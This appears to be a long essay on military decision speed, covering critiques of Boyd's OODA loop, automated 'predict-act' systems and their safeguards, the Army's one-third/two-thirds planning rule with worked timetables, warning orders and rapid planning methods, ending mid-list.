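Alastair Luft argues in *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (The Strategy Bridge, 2020) that if the information is poor or the orientation flawed, speed only brings on the wrong action sooner. In 1950, General Douglas MacArthur rushed his forces into North Korea, having misjudged what the Chinese would do. The advance helped bring China into the war and led to a series of defeats that winter.

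Boyd's defenders reply that he also recognized the limits of speed. In Osinga's account, tempo is of little use to people who misread events, and a commander who reacts quickly but is always surprised has learned nothing from his earlier cycles. This is a fair reading of Boyd, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a defender can attribute a fast army's defeat to bad orientation and a slow army's victory to good orientation. Boyd's evidence, mainly examples from the history of land warfare, does not settle the matter, and even Osinga, a sympathetic reader, calls the survey "somewhat selective and biased". A proper test would measure decision times across many battles, including those the slower side won, and judge each side's orientation without knowing the result.

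Luft's other criticism is that officers remember that tempo includes speed but forget that it also includes rhythm. He borrows the idea of a half-beat from the martial artist Bruce Lee. A boxer who throws a jab and then a cross is most vulnerable between the two punches, when he has committed to the first and not yet started the second. An opponent can exploit the gap by lulling him with slow movements and then speeding up, or by rushing him into a commitment and then delaying the final blow.

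Comparing the two sides' deadlines shows more exactly when a faster decision is worse. Suppose the enemy column heading for the bridge could switch to another crossing, but only if its commander gives the order by 13:00. The defending battalion starts to move two hours after its own commander decides. If she decides at 09:00, the enemy commander sees the battalion set off at 11:00 and has two hours to change his route. If she decides at 11:30, he sees it set off at 13:30, too late to respond. Her best time to decide is therefore between 11:00, when her move would begin just as his chance to respond ends, and 12:00, her own deadline.

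Other writers have extended the point to much longer periods. Price observes that an insurgent can keep the initiative at a slow tempo by outlasting his opponent, and U.S. joint planning doctrine accepts that a commander may do better at a reduced pace. Lenane, in *The Long Slow OODA Loop*, gives the example of Guadalcanal in the Second World War. Admiral Ernest King insisted on attacking in the summer of 1942, when almost nobody, including the Japanese, expected the United States to be ready before the middle of 1943. The campaign took six months and the Americans botched much of it, but in Lenane's view the unexpectedly early attack gave them an advantage that their mistakes did not erase.

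Osinga replies that Boyd cared about relative tempo and about varying the pace, since an enemy can learn to predict a steady one. But he concedes that Boyd often recommended going through the loop faster, so the popular reading exaggerates a real part of his advice.

The most damaging doubt about the OODA loop concerns scale. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, questions whether a model of one pilot against another describes a headquarters, let alone a government. A large organisation contains many interdependent loops that run at different speeds, so bad information can enter at more points, and authority over different decisions is held by different people. Leaders who talk of outpacing the adversary's loop are also tempted to assume that he thinks as they do and knows what they know. Tracing the idea to flight tests instead of Korean dogfights does not resolve the doubt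 about scale, since both are contests between aircraft.

Boyd's answer for armies, in his briefing *Patterns of Conflict*, which Osinga quotes, was that each level has its own cycle, and the quick rhythm of the lower levels should work "within the slower rhythm but larger pattern at higher levels". A platoon may complete its loop in minutes and a corps in days. So a corps commander shouldn't try to match the platoon's pace, or she will be as overloaded as one who has to rule on forty bridges in an afternoon.

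Osinga defends Boyd but gives up most of the popular claim as it applies to states. He holds that winning through faster loops fits only the tactical level, and that strategy depends on slower and less direct kinds of adaptation. He also notes that Boyd's survey of conflict left out nuclear strategy. That is a serious omission for anyone applying the loop to a crisis between nuclear powers, because each government needs the other to understand its signals and have time to back down. A pilot gains when his opponent panics, but a president facing a nuclear-armed rival does not, because the confusion Boyd wanted to cause would affect the people who control the rival's missiles. Daniels cites a wargame that the research organisation RAND ran in 2020, in which decisions at machine speed led to quicker escalation and the machines struggled to respond to signals of de-escalation as people might.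 A wargame shows what could happen and not how likely it is, but the danger this one illustrates follows from Boyd's own logic.

### From OODA to "predict-act"

In November 2026 Sam White, who helps to run a strategy centre at the U.S. Army War College, argued that armed forces are dismantling the loop in order to speed it up. White (2026) describes three stages:

- Software merges observing and orienting into *recognition*. The F-35 fighter already combines its sensor feeds into a single picture on the pilot's visor.
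- Software moves on to *anticipation* and forecasts what the enemy will do next, such as where he will set up defensive positions several days from now.
- Anticipating and deciding collapse into *prediction*. The system calculates one outcome with a confidence score, and if the score passes a preset threshold, it acts. White calls this "predict-act".

At the third stage, someone decides in advance the conditions under which the machine will act, and no one decides whether to act in each case. White expects setting these conditions to become the commander's main job. His examples include automated air defences, and drones in Ukraine that steer themselves through the last part of an attack when jamming cuts them off from their operators.

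Some pre-approved plans depend on a forecast instead of a visible condition. A captain ordered to act once tanks reach the ridge can look at the ridge, and his commander can later ask whether he saw correctly. If the condition is a 95% chance that the enemy will cross tonight, neither can check it by looking, so part of the real authority passes to the people who built the forecasting model and chose its data.

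White's evidence is uneven across the three stages. The weapons he lists do act on predictions, but only in narrow tasks lasting a few seconds. For larger operations, he cites software that proposes courses of action with confidence levels attached, but a commander can still reject its proposals. He has shown that predict-act exists in weapons, but its spread to command is a forecast.

He sees three main dangers. An enemy could feed false data to the sensors and provoke a response it has planned for. Models trained on past events may miss something new, which a creative opponent could exploit. Automated systems on opposite sides could also set each other off, as trading algorithms did in the market crash of May 2010, and draw two nuclear powers into what White calls an "algorithmic flash war" before their leaders know a crisis has begun.

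To reduce these dangers he proposes the following safeguards:

- Build in circuit breakers, and filters that warn commanders of possible deception.
- Make restraint the automatic response to uncertainty, for instance a defensive posture or silent standby.
- Have commanders set the confidence threshold for each situation, close to certainty in a murky crisis and lower in a fast defensive fight.
- Give specialist teams the job of attacking and deceiving their own side's systems.
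- Audit staffs at random by making them reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind a machine-generated plan.

Simple decision theory supports a variable threshold. Let M be the harm from failing to respond to a real attack, F the harm from responding to a false one, and p the probability that the attack is real. Responding is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, that is, when p is above F/(F + M). For a ship under missile attack, missing a real missile might be nine times as bad as firing at nothing, which puts the threshold at 10%. In a border crisis, a mistaken strike might be 99 times as bad as a late response, which puts it at 99%. Whoever sets the threshold is judging in advance how bad each mistake would be, so the commander should set it herself and not leave it to a technician or a default setting.

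A 99% threshold is useful only if the events a system rates at 99% happen about 99 times in 100. Engineers can test this for incoming missiles by running many trials, but they have no comparable set of border crises. The confidence score is therefore least reliable where White wants to require the highest confidence. Deception makes this worse, because a well-made fake can produce a high score. For such crises, his proposal to make restraint the default probably matters more than any choice of threshold.

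Readers who commented beneath White's article objected that he had misread his sources. One complained that he used the simplified four-step loop and ignored the arrows Boyd had drawn between the steps. Another argued that the fused picture on a pilot's visor improves observation but does nothing for orientation, the continuous work of testing a view of the world and discarding it when necessary. On this view, merging the two steps would bypass orientation instead of speeding it up.

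The second commenter made a similar complaint about White's use of Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people decide under pressure. White cites Klein's finding that such people recognise a pattern and respond without comparing options, and says that the new technology has automated this step. In the commenter's summary, Klein's experts also notice when something they expected is missing, imagine how a response would play out until they see where it fails, and build a story of what is causing events. Software that classifies patterns covers only the recognition step. The other abilities matter most when the enemy is lying or the situation is new.

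The criticism of White's reading of Boyd is sound. Boyd's diagram already lets people act without an explicit decision, so skipping that step can't be what is new about predict-act. The difference is where the response comes from. The captain's habits keep developing, and he can notice halfway through that something is wrong. A confidence score, as the commenter puts it, is "calcified history", the product of data, labels and assumptions that people settled months or years before the crisis. Whether predict-act replaces the loop or grows out of it affects the remedy, though White considers the question academic because armed forces are fielding the systems either way. Better thresholds and circuit breakers might be enough if the only trouble were that machines act too soon. But if people have also stopped questioning the picture those machines give them, someone has to keep questioning it.

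The commenter accepts White's safeguards as necessary and would add short, deliberate pauses, with their length depending on the echelon and the stakes. In each pause, someone would ask whether a label on the screen is a fact or a probability, and which single piece of evidence would most change the assessment. A ship's crew with a missile seconds away can't stop to ask, so they have to ask their questions before they switch the system on. The operational forecasts White describes extend days ahead, so a headquarters that has worked out its latest useful decision time can usually spare ten minutes for both questions.

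## Dividing the available time between headquarters and subordinates

In a large force, much of the work between a commander's decision and its effect is further planning. Once a brigade issues its order, the battalions, companies and platoons below it must each plan their own part in turn. If the brigade is still improving its plan on the last evening, the lower levels can only pass it on and hope it works.

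### The one-third/two-thirds rule

The U.S. Army tries to prevent this with the one-third/two-thirds rule, under which a headquarters uses at most a third of the available time and leaves the rest to its subordinates. According to Perez, the rule is meant to give subordinate units as much time as possible to plan and prepare, and headquarters should follow it even when only a few hours remain. Harrell, whose references include the November 2024 edition of the Army's planning manual, *Planning and Orders Production* (FM 5-0), says divisions should time their orders by the same rule.

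Subordinates need the time to write orders, but also to rehearse, load ammunition, test radios, look at the ground and sleep. The rule also lets the officers in between use their own judgement. A battalion commander with sixteen hours can look for a better way of doing his task, and can tell the brigade if part of its plan won't work. With one hour, he can do little more than copy out the brigade's order with his own companies' names in it, so the brigade has in effect written the battalion's plan, even though he still has formal authority over it.

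Suppose a brigade receives a mission at 06:00 on Monday and must attack at 06:00 on Thursday, 72 hours later. Four headquarters plan in sequence, each starting only when it receives the order from above. The table compares the results if each headquarters uses a third of the time it has left with the results if each uses half.

| Headquarters | Taking a third | Order goes out | Taking half | Order goes out |
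|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brigade | 24 hours | Tuesday 06:00 | 36 hours | Tuesday 18:00 |
| Battalion | 16 hours | Tuesday 22:00 | 18 hours | Wednesday 12:00 |
| Company | 10.7 hours | Wednesday 08:40 | 9 hours | Wednesday 21:00 |
| Platoon | 7.1 hours | Wednesday 15:47 | 4.5 hours | Thursday 01:30 |
| Left for the soldiers | 14.2 hours | | 4.5 hours | |

Even when every headquarters follows the rule, the soldiers who carry out the attack get only a fifth of the 72 hours, which is the end of Wednesday afternoon and one night. If each headquarters instead takes half the remaining time, the soldiers hear the plan at 1:30 a.m. and attack a few hours later.

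In general, if *n* headquarters plan one after another and each takes a fraction *f* of the time it has left, then out of *T* hours the soldiers get

time left = T × (1 − f)ⁿ

The more headquarters have to plan, the less time the soldiers get. If the 72 hours start when a division receives the mission, five headquarters have to plan and the soldiers get 9.5 hours. If the brigade could send its order straight to the companies, only three would have to plan, and the soldiers would get 21.3 hours.

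A headquarters that takes only a third of the time it has left can still take too much. Soldiers need the same amount of sleep when the deadline is closer, and the drive to the start line takes just as long. Suppose they need at least 12 hours for all this. With 72 hours available, the rule leaves them enough, but with 36 it leaves them only 7.1. Solving the formula for *f* gives 1 − (12/36)^(1/4), so with 36 hours available, each of the four headquarters can take no more than about 24% of the time it has left.

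It is easy to underestimate how much time soldiers lose when a headquarters runs late. If the brigade takes 30 hours instead of 24 and each level below still takes a third of the time that remains, every level loses only an eighth of its time. But the lower headquarters may not be able to plan any faster. If they take as long as before, the soldiers lose all six hours and have 8.2 left instead of 14.2.

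### Starting the clock earlier

Headquarters can also increase *T* by planning further ahead. Harrell proposes that a division split the work among three cells, with one controlling the current fight, another finishing the orders for the next, and a third planning the one after that. His example is the U.S. 9th Infantry Division in Normandy, which passed through another division's lines on 14 June 1944, seized crossings over the River Douve on the 16th, reached the west coast of the peninsula by the 18th, and turned north to attack Cherbourg on the 19th. If the division had waited for each operation to end before planning the next, it would have had about two days each time. If five headquarters had then each taken a third of the remaining time, the soldiers would have had little more than six hours.

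In peacetime, the notice can be much longer. Ross Coffman, then a brigadier general, argued that the one-third rule is for short-notice planning. For training events, Coffman (2018) recommends in *The Major's Guide to Hurting Soldiers* that the division publish its orders nine months ahead, the brigade six months, the battalion four months and the company 13 weeks. This schedule is closer to the rule than he suggests, because the brigade and battalion each take exactly a third of their time (three of nine months and two of six), and the company takes about a quarter of its four months.

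### Warning orders and planning in parallel

The Monday-to-Thursday timetable assumes that a battalion does nothing until the brigade has finished. In practice, headquarters can use warning orders to let the battalion begin much sooner. The Center for Army Lessons Learned describes how this works:

- **On receiving the mission**, the headquarters sends a first warning order. At a minimum, this gives the type of operation, its general location, an initial timeline and any movement or reconnaissance that should begin at once.
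- **After analysing the mission**, it sends a second. By now the staff has drafted a mission statement, and the commander has issued a first version of her intent and some guidance for the planners.

A third warning order usually follows once the commander has chosen a course of action. The U.S. Army manual *Staff Organization and Operations*, since replaced, also showed three warning orders before the full order in its diagram of the planning process.

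After the first warning order, a battalion can send out scouts, repair vehicles and let its crews sleep. After the second, it can analyse its own task and sketch options, and after the third it can finish most of its plan. This is parallel planning, in which several echelons plan at once. It becomes collaborative planning when the battalion also helps shape the brigade's plan, by suggesting courses of action or pointing out conflicts before the brigade publishes it.

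Suppose that in the 72-hour example each headquarters below the brigade still needs the same number of hours to plan, but can do half of that planning before the order from above arrives.

| Headquarters | Planning done early | Planning after the higher order | Order goes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brigade | none | 24 hours | Tuesday 06:00 |
| Battalion | 8 hours | 8 hours | Tuesday 14:00 |
| Company | 5.3 hours | 5.3 hours | Tuesday 19:20 |
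| Platoon | 3.6 hours | 3.6 hours | Tuesday 22:53 |

The soldiers now have 31.1 hours instead of 14.2, a gain of 16.9, and can rehearse in daylight for all of Wednesday. The brigade still has its full 24 hours. If the lower headquarters can do only a quarter of their planning early, the gain is 8.4 hours. In general, the gain is the share of planning done early multiplied by 33.8 hours, the total time that the battalion, company and platoon spend planning. They can't do all of it early, because nobody can finish a plan without knowing what the higher plan requires.

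Harrell recommends that in fast fighting the headquarters give the first warning order by voice and combine the other two in one document. This saves the staff some writing. But if the headquarters waits to send the combined document until the commander has chosen a course of action, the battalions lose hours they could have spent on their own analysis. If it sends the document earlier, they start work on a course of action she hasn't yet chosen.

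Planning together also takes time. The Mission Command Training Program's *FY 23 Mission Command Training in Large-Scale Combat Operation, Key Observations* (2024), a handbook by officers who observe large U.S. Army exercises, describes a corps meeting on protecting the force at which so many sections and units are due to speak that each would get four minutes in an hour. Leaders at some headquarters go from meeting to meeting without time to prepare or to absorb what they have heard. Staffs also wait for the next scheduled meeting to get a decision. If a plan is ready at 14:00 and the approval meeting is at 20:00, everyone loses six hours to the headquarters' meeting schedule.

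### How early work ties the commander's hands

Parallel planning takes some authority away from the commander. Suppose the brigade has the 72 hours to prepare a defence instead of an attack, and the enemy could cross the river in its sector at either of two places. At 16:00 on Monday, brigade headquarters issues the second warning order, telling the battalions to expect to defend the northern crossing. By 02:00 on Tuesday, when the brigade commander is due to choose which crossing to defend, the battalions have done eight hours of planning for the north, but she now thinks the south would be better.

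If nobody had started early, she could choose the south without losing any extra time. Now the battalions would have to throw away their work and spend 16 hours on a new plan after the brigade's order. Even if the companies and platoons could still do half their planning early, the soldiers' time would fall from 31.1 hours to 23.1. She would be right to consider those eight hours, because her soldiers would really lose them. The south therefore has to be enough better to make up for the loss, and if it is only slightly better, she will probably defend the north.

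The soldiers still gain from the early start, since they would have had only 14.2 hours if everyone had waited. But the commander has lost some of her freedom to choose, and whoever drafted Monday's warning order has gained influence over the plan. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior loses control because she knows too little. Here the commander may know which option is best but find that switching to it would now take too much time.

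Moving heavy equipment limits the commander's choice more than planning does. Suppose that sending the engineers' mines and wire north on Monday evening would save four hours if she chooses the northern crossing, but lose six if she chooses the southern one and the trucks have to come back. If only hours matter, the trucks should leave early only if she is more than 60% likely to choose the north. But sending them raises that likelihood, because the north then becomes the better-supplied crossing. If a staff officer is 65% sure on Monday that she will choose the north and sends the trucks, he may be proved right on Tuesday partly because he sent them.

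Higher headquarters makes some choices before the brigade starts planning. Harrell wants divisions to issue warning orders early enough for the staff who assign targets to request air strikes and other outside support 72 to 96 hours before an operation. The Mission Command Training Program describes a targeting plan that commanders approve 72 hours ahead and units do not always correct when the situation changes. A brigade that receives its mission 72 hours ahead may find that its superiors have already chosen most of the targets. In one exercise, the U.S. Army's III Armored Corps kept more of these choices open by meeting briefly three times a day to revise the targets.

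The same problem arose on a far larger scale in the railway mobilisations of 1914, when whole armies were in motion. A brigade commander can limit it by deciding what to settle in her warning orders and what to leave open.

### What a warning order should leave open

A headquarters can safely announce early anything that will be true under every option it is still considering. The battalions will need fuel, ammunition, rest and scouts at the river whichever crossing the commander picks. The order should leave open anything that differs between the options, such as which crossing to defend, which battalion has the main task and where the heavy equipment goes. It should also give the time when the commander will choose, so that subordinates know how long to stay ready for either crossing.

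An order sent early may be vague, which makes it less useful. But Coffman says that the unit below "would rather have what you know now than wait for perfect information late". The brigade can make an early order useful by marking which parts are firm. It might write: "Defend one of two crossings. North is more likely. Scout both. Move no mines before 02:00, when the commander will choose."

A battalion loses preparation time when the commander keeps the choice of crossing open. Suppose it does eight hours of early work for both crossings, and only four of those hours turn out to be useful. If it prepares only for the more likely crossing, all eight hours are useful when the guess is right and none are when it is wrong. The more likely of two crossings has at least an even chance, so preparing for it alone gives four or more useful hours on average. A staff that thinks only about saving time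 will therefore tend to favour one crossing. If the commander wants a real choice on Tuesday morning, she has to tell the staff so on Monday and accept that her soldiers will lose some preparation.

Even a small instruction in a warning order can remove one of the commander's options. In the earlier example, the order telling the captain to start moving his explosives for the road bridge left most of her options open, since two of the three courses of action needed them. But only one course of action required a tank company on the far bank, and if the same order had sent that company to another sector, that option would have been gone before she saw it. Holding the tanks at a road junction within reach of the river would have lost some time but kept the option available.

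She can also use the early notice to find mistakes in her plan. A battalion commander who reads on Monday afternoon that he will probably defend the north can drive there and discover that the only road is under water. If he reports this by Monday evening, the plan is still easy to change. By Wednesday a change would be difficult, and he may see no point in mentioning the road. So a warning order should include a deadline for objections, preferably before anyone has moved anything that is hard to bring back.

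### Whether headquarters keep to the rule

Most of the evidence comes from officers who watch exercises and report what they often see, so it doesn't reliably show how often the rule is broken. Older research shows why the rule is hard to keep. In *Battalion-Level Command and Control at the National Training Center*, a RAND study, Grossman (1994) examined battalions exercising at the U.S. Army's desert training ground in California. He concluded that their staffs had difficulty producing adequate plans, managing preparation for battle and influencing the fight once it began. A staff that struggles to produce an adequate plan will be tempted to spend more time on it, and preparation then suffers further. Grossman recommended better training at home and digital planning tools, both of which could let a staff finish sooner without producing a worse plan.

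*Company Performance at the National Training Center* (Hallmark and Crowley, 1997), a later RAND study, suggests that subordinates may gain more from rehearsing than from polishing their plans. It found that companies could manage basic planning but not complex planning, and that they planned better than they executed. They were particularly weak at controlling direct fire, which means deciding who shoots at what when the enemy is in sight, a skill soldiers improve by practising together. The study doesn't show that late orders caused the weakness, but if execution is the weaker skill, a headquarters does more harm by cutting rehearsal time than by cutting planning time.

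Observers at the Joint Readiness Training Center now recommend that brigades follow the rule, according to Garlick and Devine (2025) in *Training Battalions to Fight and Win in LSCO*. A brigade with a three-day battle period would plan and issue its order in 24 hours, leaving 48 for everyone below. But Garlick and Devine, who both train units for the U.S. Army, think real operations would often be much faster. In the Army's large simulated exercises, they write, divisions often issue orders that drastically change a brigade's task and purpose less than twelve hours before it has to act.

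With twelve hours left, the rule gives the brigade 4 hours, the battalion 2 hours 40 minutes, the company 1 hour 47 minutes and the platoon 1 hour 11 minutes. The soldiers get the remaining 2 hours 22 minutes. Garlick and Devine doubt that even the best brigade could produce a plan in under four hours on a real battlefield. If the brigade took eight hours and everyone below it still kept to the rule, platoon leaders would have 36 minutes to plan and the soldiers would have about 70 minutes.

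In the exercises, these late changes seem to work. The people playing the battalion commanders sit in the same room as the brigade staff, and each moves a whole battalion on a computer. They can act as soon as they understand the change, because they have no companies or platoons to brief. The brigade staff are also well rested, and the enemy isn't jamming their radios. So a division can change a brigade's task at the last minute, see the brigade's icons move on time and conclude that the change was harmless, even though real companies and platoons would have lost time to prepare.

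Garlick and Devine don't expect the rule to save a brigade in this position. They want battalions to rehearse plays, like those Perez recommends for companies, that a commander can order with one word over the radio. That might work when the new task resembles one of the plays. It would do less for the brigade's real authority over its own plan, since the brigade has so little time that it can hardly question the division's orders.

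### Signs that headquarters is taking too much

The most direct check is to compare when a headquarters received its mission, when its subordinates received its order and when they have to act. In the 72-hour example, if the battalions have the order at hour 24, the brigade has used a third of the time. A brigade can record these times for every order and see how its share changes when the pace rises.

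Subordinates have to report when they receive an order. The Mission Command Training Program found that divisions published orders as sets of links to files on a network and assumed that "message sent" meant "message received". Some of the files were too large for the available bandwidth. If a brigade publishes its order at hour 24 but the battalions can't open it until hour 30, the brigade's log will show that it kept to the rule, even though it has used more than 40% of the time. A short acknowledgement from each battalion would reveal the problem straight away.

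Skipped rehearsals are another warning sign, because rehearsals come near the end and are easy to cut. Harrell expects a division to brief each new phase of an operation to its units, have them explain their part back and then rehearse. If the units never get past the briefing, somebody above them has probably used up their time. A company order that repeats the battalion's almost word for word is also a bad sign, since the company commander may have had no time to think about it.

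Earlier signs can appear in supply and reconnaissance. According to the Mission Command Training Program, supply units that get too little notice estimate needs from generic averages and then deliver all the ammunition as emergency resupply. The commander of a division's reconnaissance force may have to guess what the division wants from him, because guidance dwindles as the pace increases and the staff plans less far ahead. Even if he guesses well, he has set part of the division's priorities himself.

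The worst outcome is that a unit carries out a plan that nobody had time to prepare or cancel. The same handbook says that planners routinely try to arrange attacks by helicopter brigades deep in enemy territory within 24 hours of take-off. They often have an unclear picture of the enemy, and other forces often fail to suppress the air defences along the route. The helicopters take off even when conditions suggest that the commander should delay or call off the attack, and in the exercises many Apaches are lost for little effect. The handbook recommends that staffs study a real case, the failed attack by the 11th Attack Helicopter Regiment on Iraq's Medina Division in 2003, and that they use a list of conditions that someone must check before take-off. The check is useful only if the staff finishes it while the commander can still call off the attack.

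## Shortening the planning and preparing options in advance

A headquarters that leaves two-thirds of the available time to its subordinates has to do its own planning quickly. It can skip some of the usual steps or do much of the work before the mission arrives. Both methods save time by relying on choices someone has already made, so a commander needs to know who made them.

### Four ways to plan faster

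The brigade staff at the river used the U.S. Army's full process to develop three courses of action for their commander. They war-gamed each one, talking through each move, the enemy's likely reply and their own response, and then compared the results. According to Warrior Rising's *About the Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)*, a summary of Army doctrine, the full process is the best way to find contingencies that need their own plans, but it can take a lot of time. Pitts (2025), in *Planning*, cites an Army guideline of 30% of the available time for analysing the mission and 20% for developing courses of action. A brigade with four hours would have 72 minutes for the analysis and 48 for developing courses of action, or 16 minutes for each of three options.

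Armies have several ways to cut this down:

| Method | What the staff leaves out | Who makes most of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| The commander directs one course of action | Rival options and the comparison | The commander, if her experience fits the case |
| The staff develops fewer options | Some of the rivals | Whoever decides which options to drop |
| Rapid decision-making and synchronization process (U.S. Army) | The comparison, and any fresh look at the mission | The authors of the existing order, and whoever notices that events have departed from it |
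| Rapid response planning process (U.S. Marines) | Most planning that isn't specific to this mission | The people who wrote and rehearsed the standing procedures |

### One option, or fewer

A commander saves the most time by choosing the course of action herself, so that her staff can spend the whole 48 minutes on it. The main argument for this approach comes from Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model, which builds on the finding that experienced people seldom compare options. They imagine carrying out their first response, and if they find a flaw, they adjust it or try another. In later experiments, skilled people's first idea was usually good, and when they abandoned it for a later one, they usually ended up with a worse choice. On this evidence, a staff would do better to look for faults in the commander's first idea than to spend half an hour developing alternatives.

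Division planning groups in the Swedish Army worked about 20% faster with a method built on this model, and their plans were somewhat bolder. Officers who tried the method in a U.S. Army experiment in 2003 mostly liked it but noticed that they tended to rush mission analysis to get to the plan.

The argument holds only if the commander has relevant experience. Pitts, a retired colonel who teaches tactics, points out that commanders are the most experienced people in their units but may never have led this kind of unit, on this kind of ground, in this kind of mission. An officer who has trained six times in the desert will plan a desert battle the seventh time, even in Germany. When Pitts commanded a tank company there, he watched an operations officer slap the map and pick a firing position that had a large hill between it and the objective. The officer had presumably recognised a pattern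 from different terrain. A staff can guard against such mistakes by supposing that the plan has already failed and asking why. In the 2003 experiment, officers found this so useful that they kept moving it earlier in their planning.

If the commander has no strong preference, the staff can develop two options instead of three. She keeps control if she chooses which two, but otherwise whoever drops the third makes part of her decision. *Risk-Decision Methodology* (Brender, 2025) describes a worse habit, in which staffs produce the option their commander has already directed "with two throwaways". If the commander has already decided, developing that option alone would be quicker and more honest.

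*What Are My Options?* (Wharton, 2024) suggests another way to give a commander more choice. Wharton, a battalion commander who got lukewarm responses when he brought commanders finished solutions as a captain, wants the staff to present every option that meets the commander's criteria, with its risks, and let the commander combine them. Suppose the commander at the river must decide which crossing to defend, whether to destroy the bridge early and where to hold the tanks. If the staff describes two options for each decision, she can combine the six options into eight plans. Some combinations won't work, and the staff can't test all eight in a war game within four hours, so she has more choice but can be less sure that her plan is sound. Wharton wants the staff to be ready to show the cumulative risk of whatever combination she picks.

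### Adjusting an order already in force

The U.S. Army's rapid decision-making and synchronization process is for changing a plan that units are already carrying out. For example, a brigade's order might put most of its anti-tank weapons at a bridge, and scouts might then report tanks on a track that planners had judged impassable. The Lightning Press' *Rapid Decision-Making and Synchronization Process (RDSP)*, an extract from a commercial handbook on Army doctrine, divides the process into five steps.

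1. **Compare the situation with the order.** The staff notice that tanks are where the order assumed none could be.
2. **Determine what decision is needed.** The chief of operations and a few specialists work out how far events have departed from the plan, while the commander directs any immediate action.
3. **Develop a course of action.** They recommend sending the anti-tank reserve to the track, or ask the commander for guidance.
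4. **Refine and validate it.** They check that the reserve can arrive in time, has enough ammunition and will still have artillery support.
5. **Implement it.** The headquarters sends a short order amending the original one.

The process has no fixed time standard, and the staff may do much of the analysis in their heads. They look for a timely solution that works and fits the commander's intent, so they don't draw up criteria or compare alternatives. If the commander has delegated the authority, her chief of staff or executive officer can implement the change without asking her.

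Harrell quotes the Army's current planning manual, which describes the process as a technique "based on an existing order". That order therefore strongly influences the result. Everyone at the brigade asks how to stop the tanks from upsetting the defence of the river, and none of the five steps prompts them to ask whether the brigade should still be defending it. At the second step, the commander can ask herself whether they would choose this plan if they were starting now. If they wouldn't, a quick adjustment will only keep the brigade on the wrong plan for longer.

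A junior officer can also have more influence here than the rules suggest. If the officer on night duty reads the scouts' report and doesn't notice that it contradicts the order, the process never starts and no decision reaches the commander.

### The Marines' six hours

A Marine expeditionary unit is a force that lives aboard ships, ready for sudden missions such as evacuating civilians. Its rapid response planning process should let it begin a mission within six hours of receiving it. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Planning Process* (2026) includes a sample timetable, which units adapt:

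| Hours since the mission arrived | Work |
|---|---|
| 0:00–0:50 | A crisis action team works out the problem, and the commanders give their guidance |
| 0:50–1:10 | Planners develop courses of action |
| 1:10–1:30 | The staff test and compare them, and the commanders decide |
| 1:30–3:00 | Planners write the order |
| 3:00–4:00 | Everyone with a main part in the mission attends a confirmation brief |
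| 4:00–6:00 | Units make their final preparations |

The commanders choose within 40 minutes of the planners starting on the options. Testing, comparing and deciding take 20 of those minutes, less than seven for each of three options. The order is ready only at the halfway point. This would break the one-third rule if the units below waited for it, but they start preparing before it arrives. On a familiar mission, such as recovering the crew of a crashed aircraft, the pilots can ready a standard set of aircraft while the infantry draw a standard load of ammunition.

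The Lightning Press describes a slower version, with an hour to develop three options and a decision soon after the two-hour mark. The confirmation brief still has to fit into an hour, though it often has more than 25 speakers and 100 slides, which leaves about 36 seconds a slide. Speakers can keep to time only by leaving out whatever follows standing procedures and mentioning the exceptions. The commander hears about a small part of the plan, and the people who wrote the procedures decided the rest, perhaps years earlier.

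The commanders can accept an option, change it or do something else. But the U.S. Marine Corps expects few big changes at this stage unless the situation is moving fast, partly because there is no time for them and partly because the staff have been working closely with the planners. Sending a reconnaissance party can limit the commanders' choices further. The party has to leave before the main force, so the commanders may approve its plan before they have seen any options for the main mission, and once the party is on its way to one landing beach, that beach is harder to give up.

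The process includes some protection against a single persuasive planner. Each staff officer prepares a separate estimate of every option, and an intelligence officer usually argues from the enemy commander's point of view. The officer who will lead the mission, and who normally also led the work on the options, speaks last to avoid influencing the others.

The U.S. Naval Institute's *Rapid Planning for the Maritime Component Commander* (2013) reports that after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, the 22nd Marine Expeditionary Unit developed, approved and carried out plans notably faster than other parts of the relief force. This is some evidence that the method is fast, but disaster relief is one of the missions these units rehearse before they sail, so the case shows little about how they would handle something new. The Marines were still teaching the six-hour standard in October 2025, when an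 officer explained it to American and Philippine marines (DVIDS, the U.S. military's media service, 2025).

### Branches, sequels and decision points

A staff with spare time can prepare options for later. It can add branches to the current plan, such as moving a company south if the enemy attacks there, and write sequels, which are plans for what to do after the current operation, depending on how it ends. In one exercise, Pitts commanded a battalion that defeated a regiment's attack but had no plan for attacking afterwards. Pitts improvised a request to strike into the next valley, and higher headquarters refused it.

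Byerly, in *Flattening the Decision Cycle in Tactical Units*, defines a decision point as an event, area, line or point on the battlefield where someone has to make a tactical decision. A commander who reaches one must decide, but is free to decide either way. Byerly suggests commanders ask each subordinate to name three decisions he expects to face and talk them through beforehand. Such a conversation can expose serious gaps. Pitts once asked a battalion's intelligence officer, operations officer and executive officer what decisions their commander was likely to face, and got three different answers.

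Pitts writes branches in the form "if this and this, then that". In one example, the battalion expects an attack elsewhere but worries about its southern flank. If it sees most of an enemy company east of a certain line, and has seen few enemy forces in the north, then Alpha company moves to a prepared position in the south. The condition about the north reduces the risk of falling for a feint. An enemy could send a company south to draw Alpha away, but he would find it harder to hide his main force as well.

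The line has to be far enough from the gap for Alpha to get there in time. Suppose a report takes ten minutes to reach the commander, she needs five to decide and Alpha needs 45 to move. If the enemy advances at 12 kilometres an hour, the staff should draw the line at least 12 kilometres from the gap. If they draw it at 8 kilometres, the enemy will get there in 40 minutes and Alpha will be 20 minutes late. The commander would still get her decision point, but too late for either option to stop the enemy at the gap.

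A trigger is whatever sets off a planned action or decision. Pitts lists three that could start a resupply of mortar ammunition:

- The leading company crosses a named line.
- Two hours have passed since the attack began.
- The mortars have fired at two listed targets, or report that they are running low.

Pitts leaves the choice to the reader. The clock is the easiest to check, but the truck will set off after two hours even if the mortars haven't fired. The leading company's position shows how the attack is going but is only a rough guide to how much ammunition is left. The mortar crew's report gives the ammunition level directly, but it depends on a busy crew and a working radio. A staff could use the report and fall back on the clock if none arrives.

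Each decision point also adds to the commander's work. From the Green Notebook's *Making Good Decisions on Time* (2022) recommends that the staff find triggers she is comfortable delegating, given the risk, so that fewer decisions reach her. The mortar truck trigger is an obvious one to delegate, but the trigger for moving Alpha probably isn't.

### Battle drills and the one-word playbook

Battle drills need no planning when the moment comes, but a leader still has to fit a rehearsed play to the enemy and the ground. Perez divides a company commander's single hour of planning into four parts:

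1. Five minutes to receive the mission and warn the platoons
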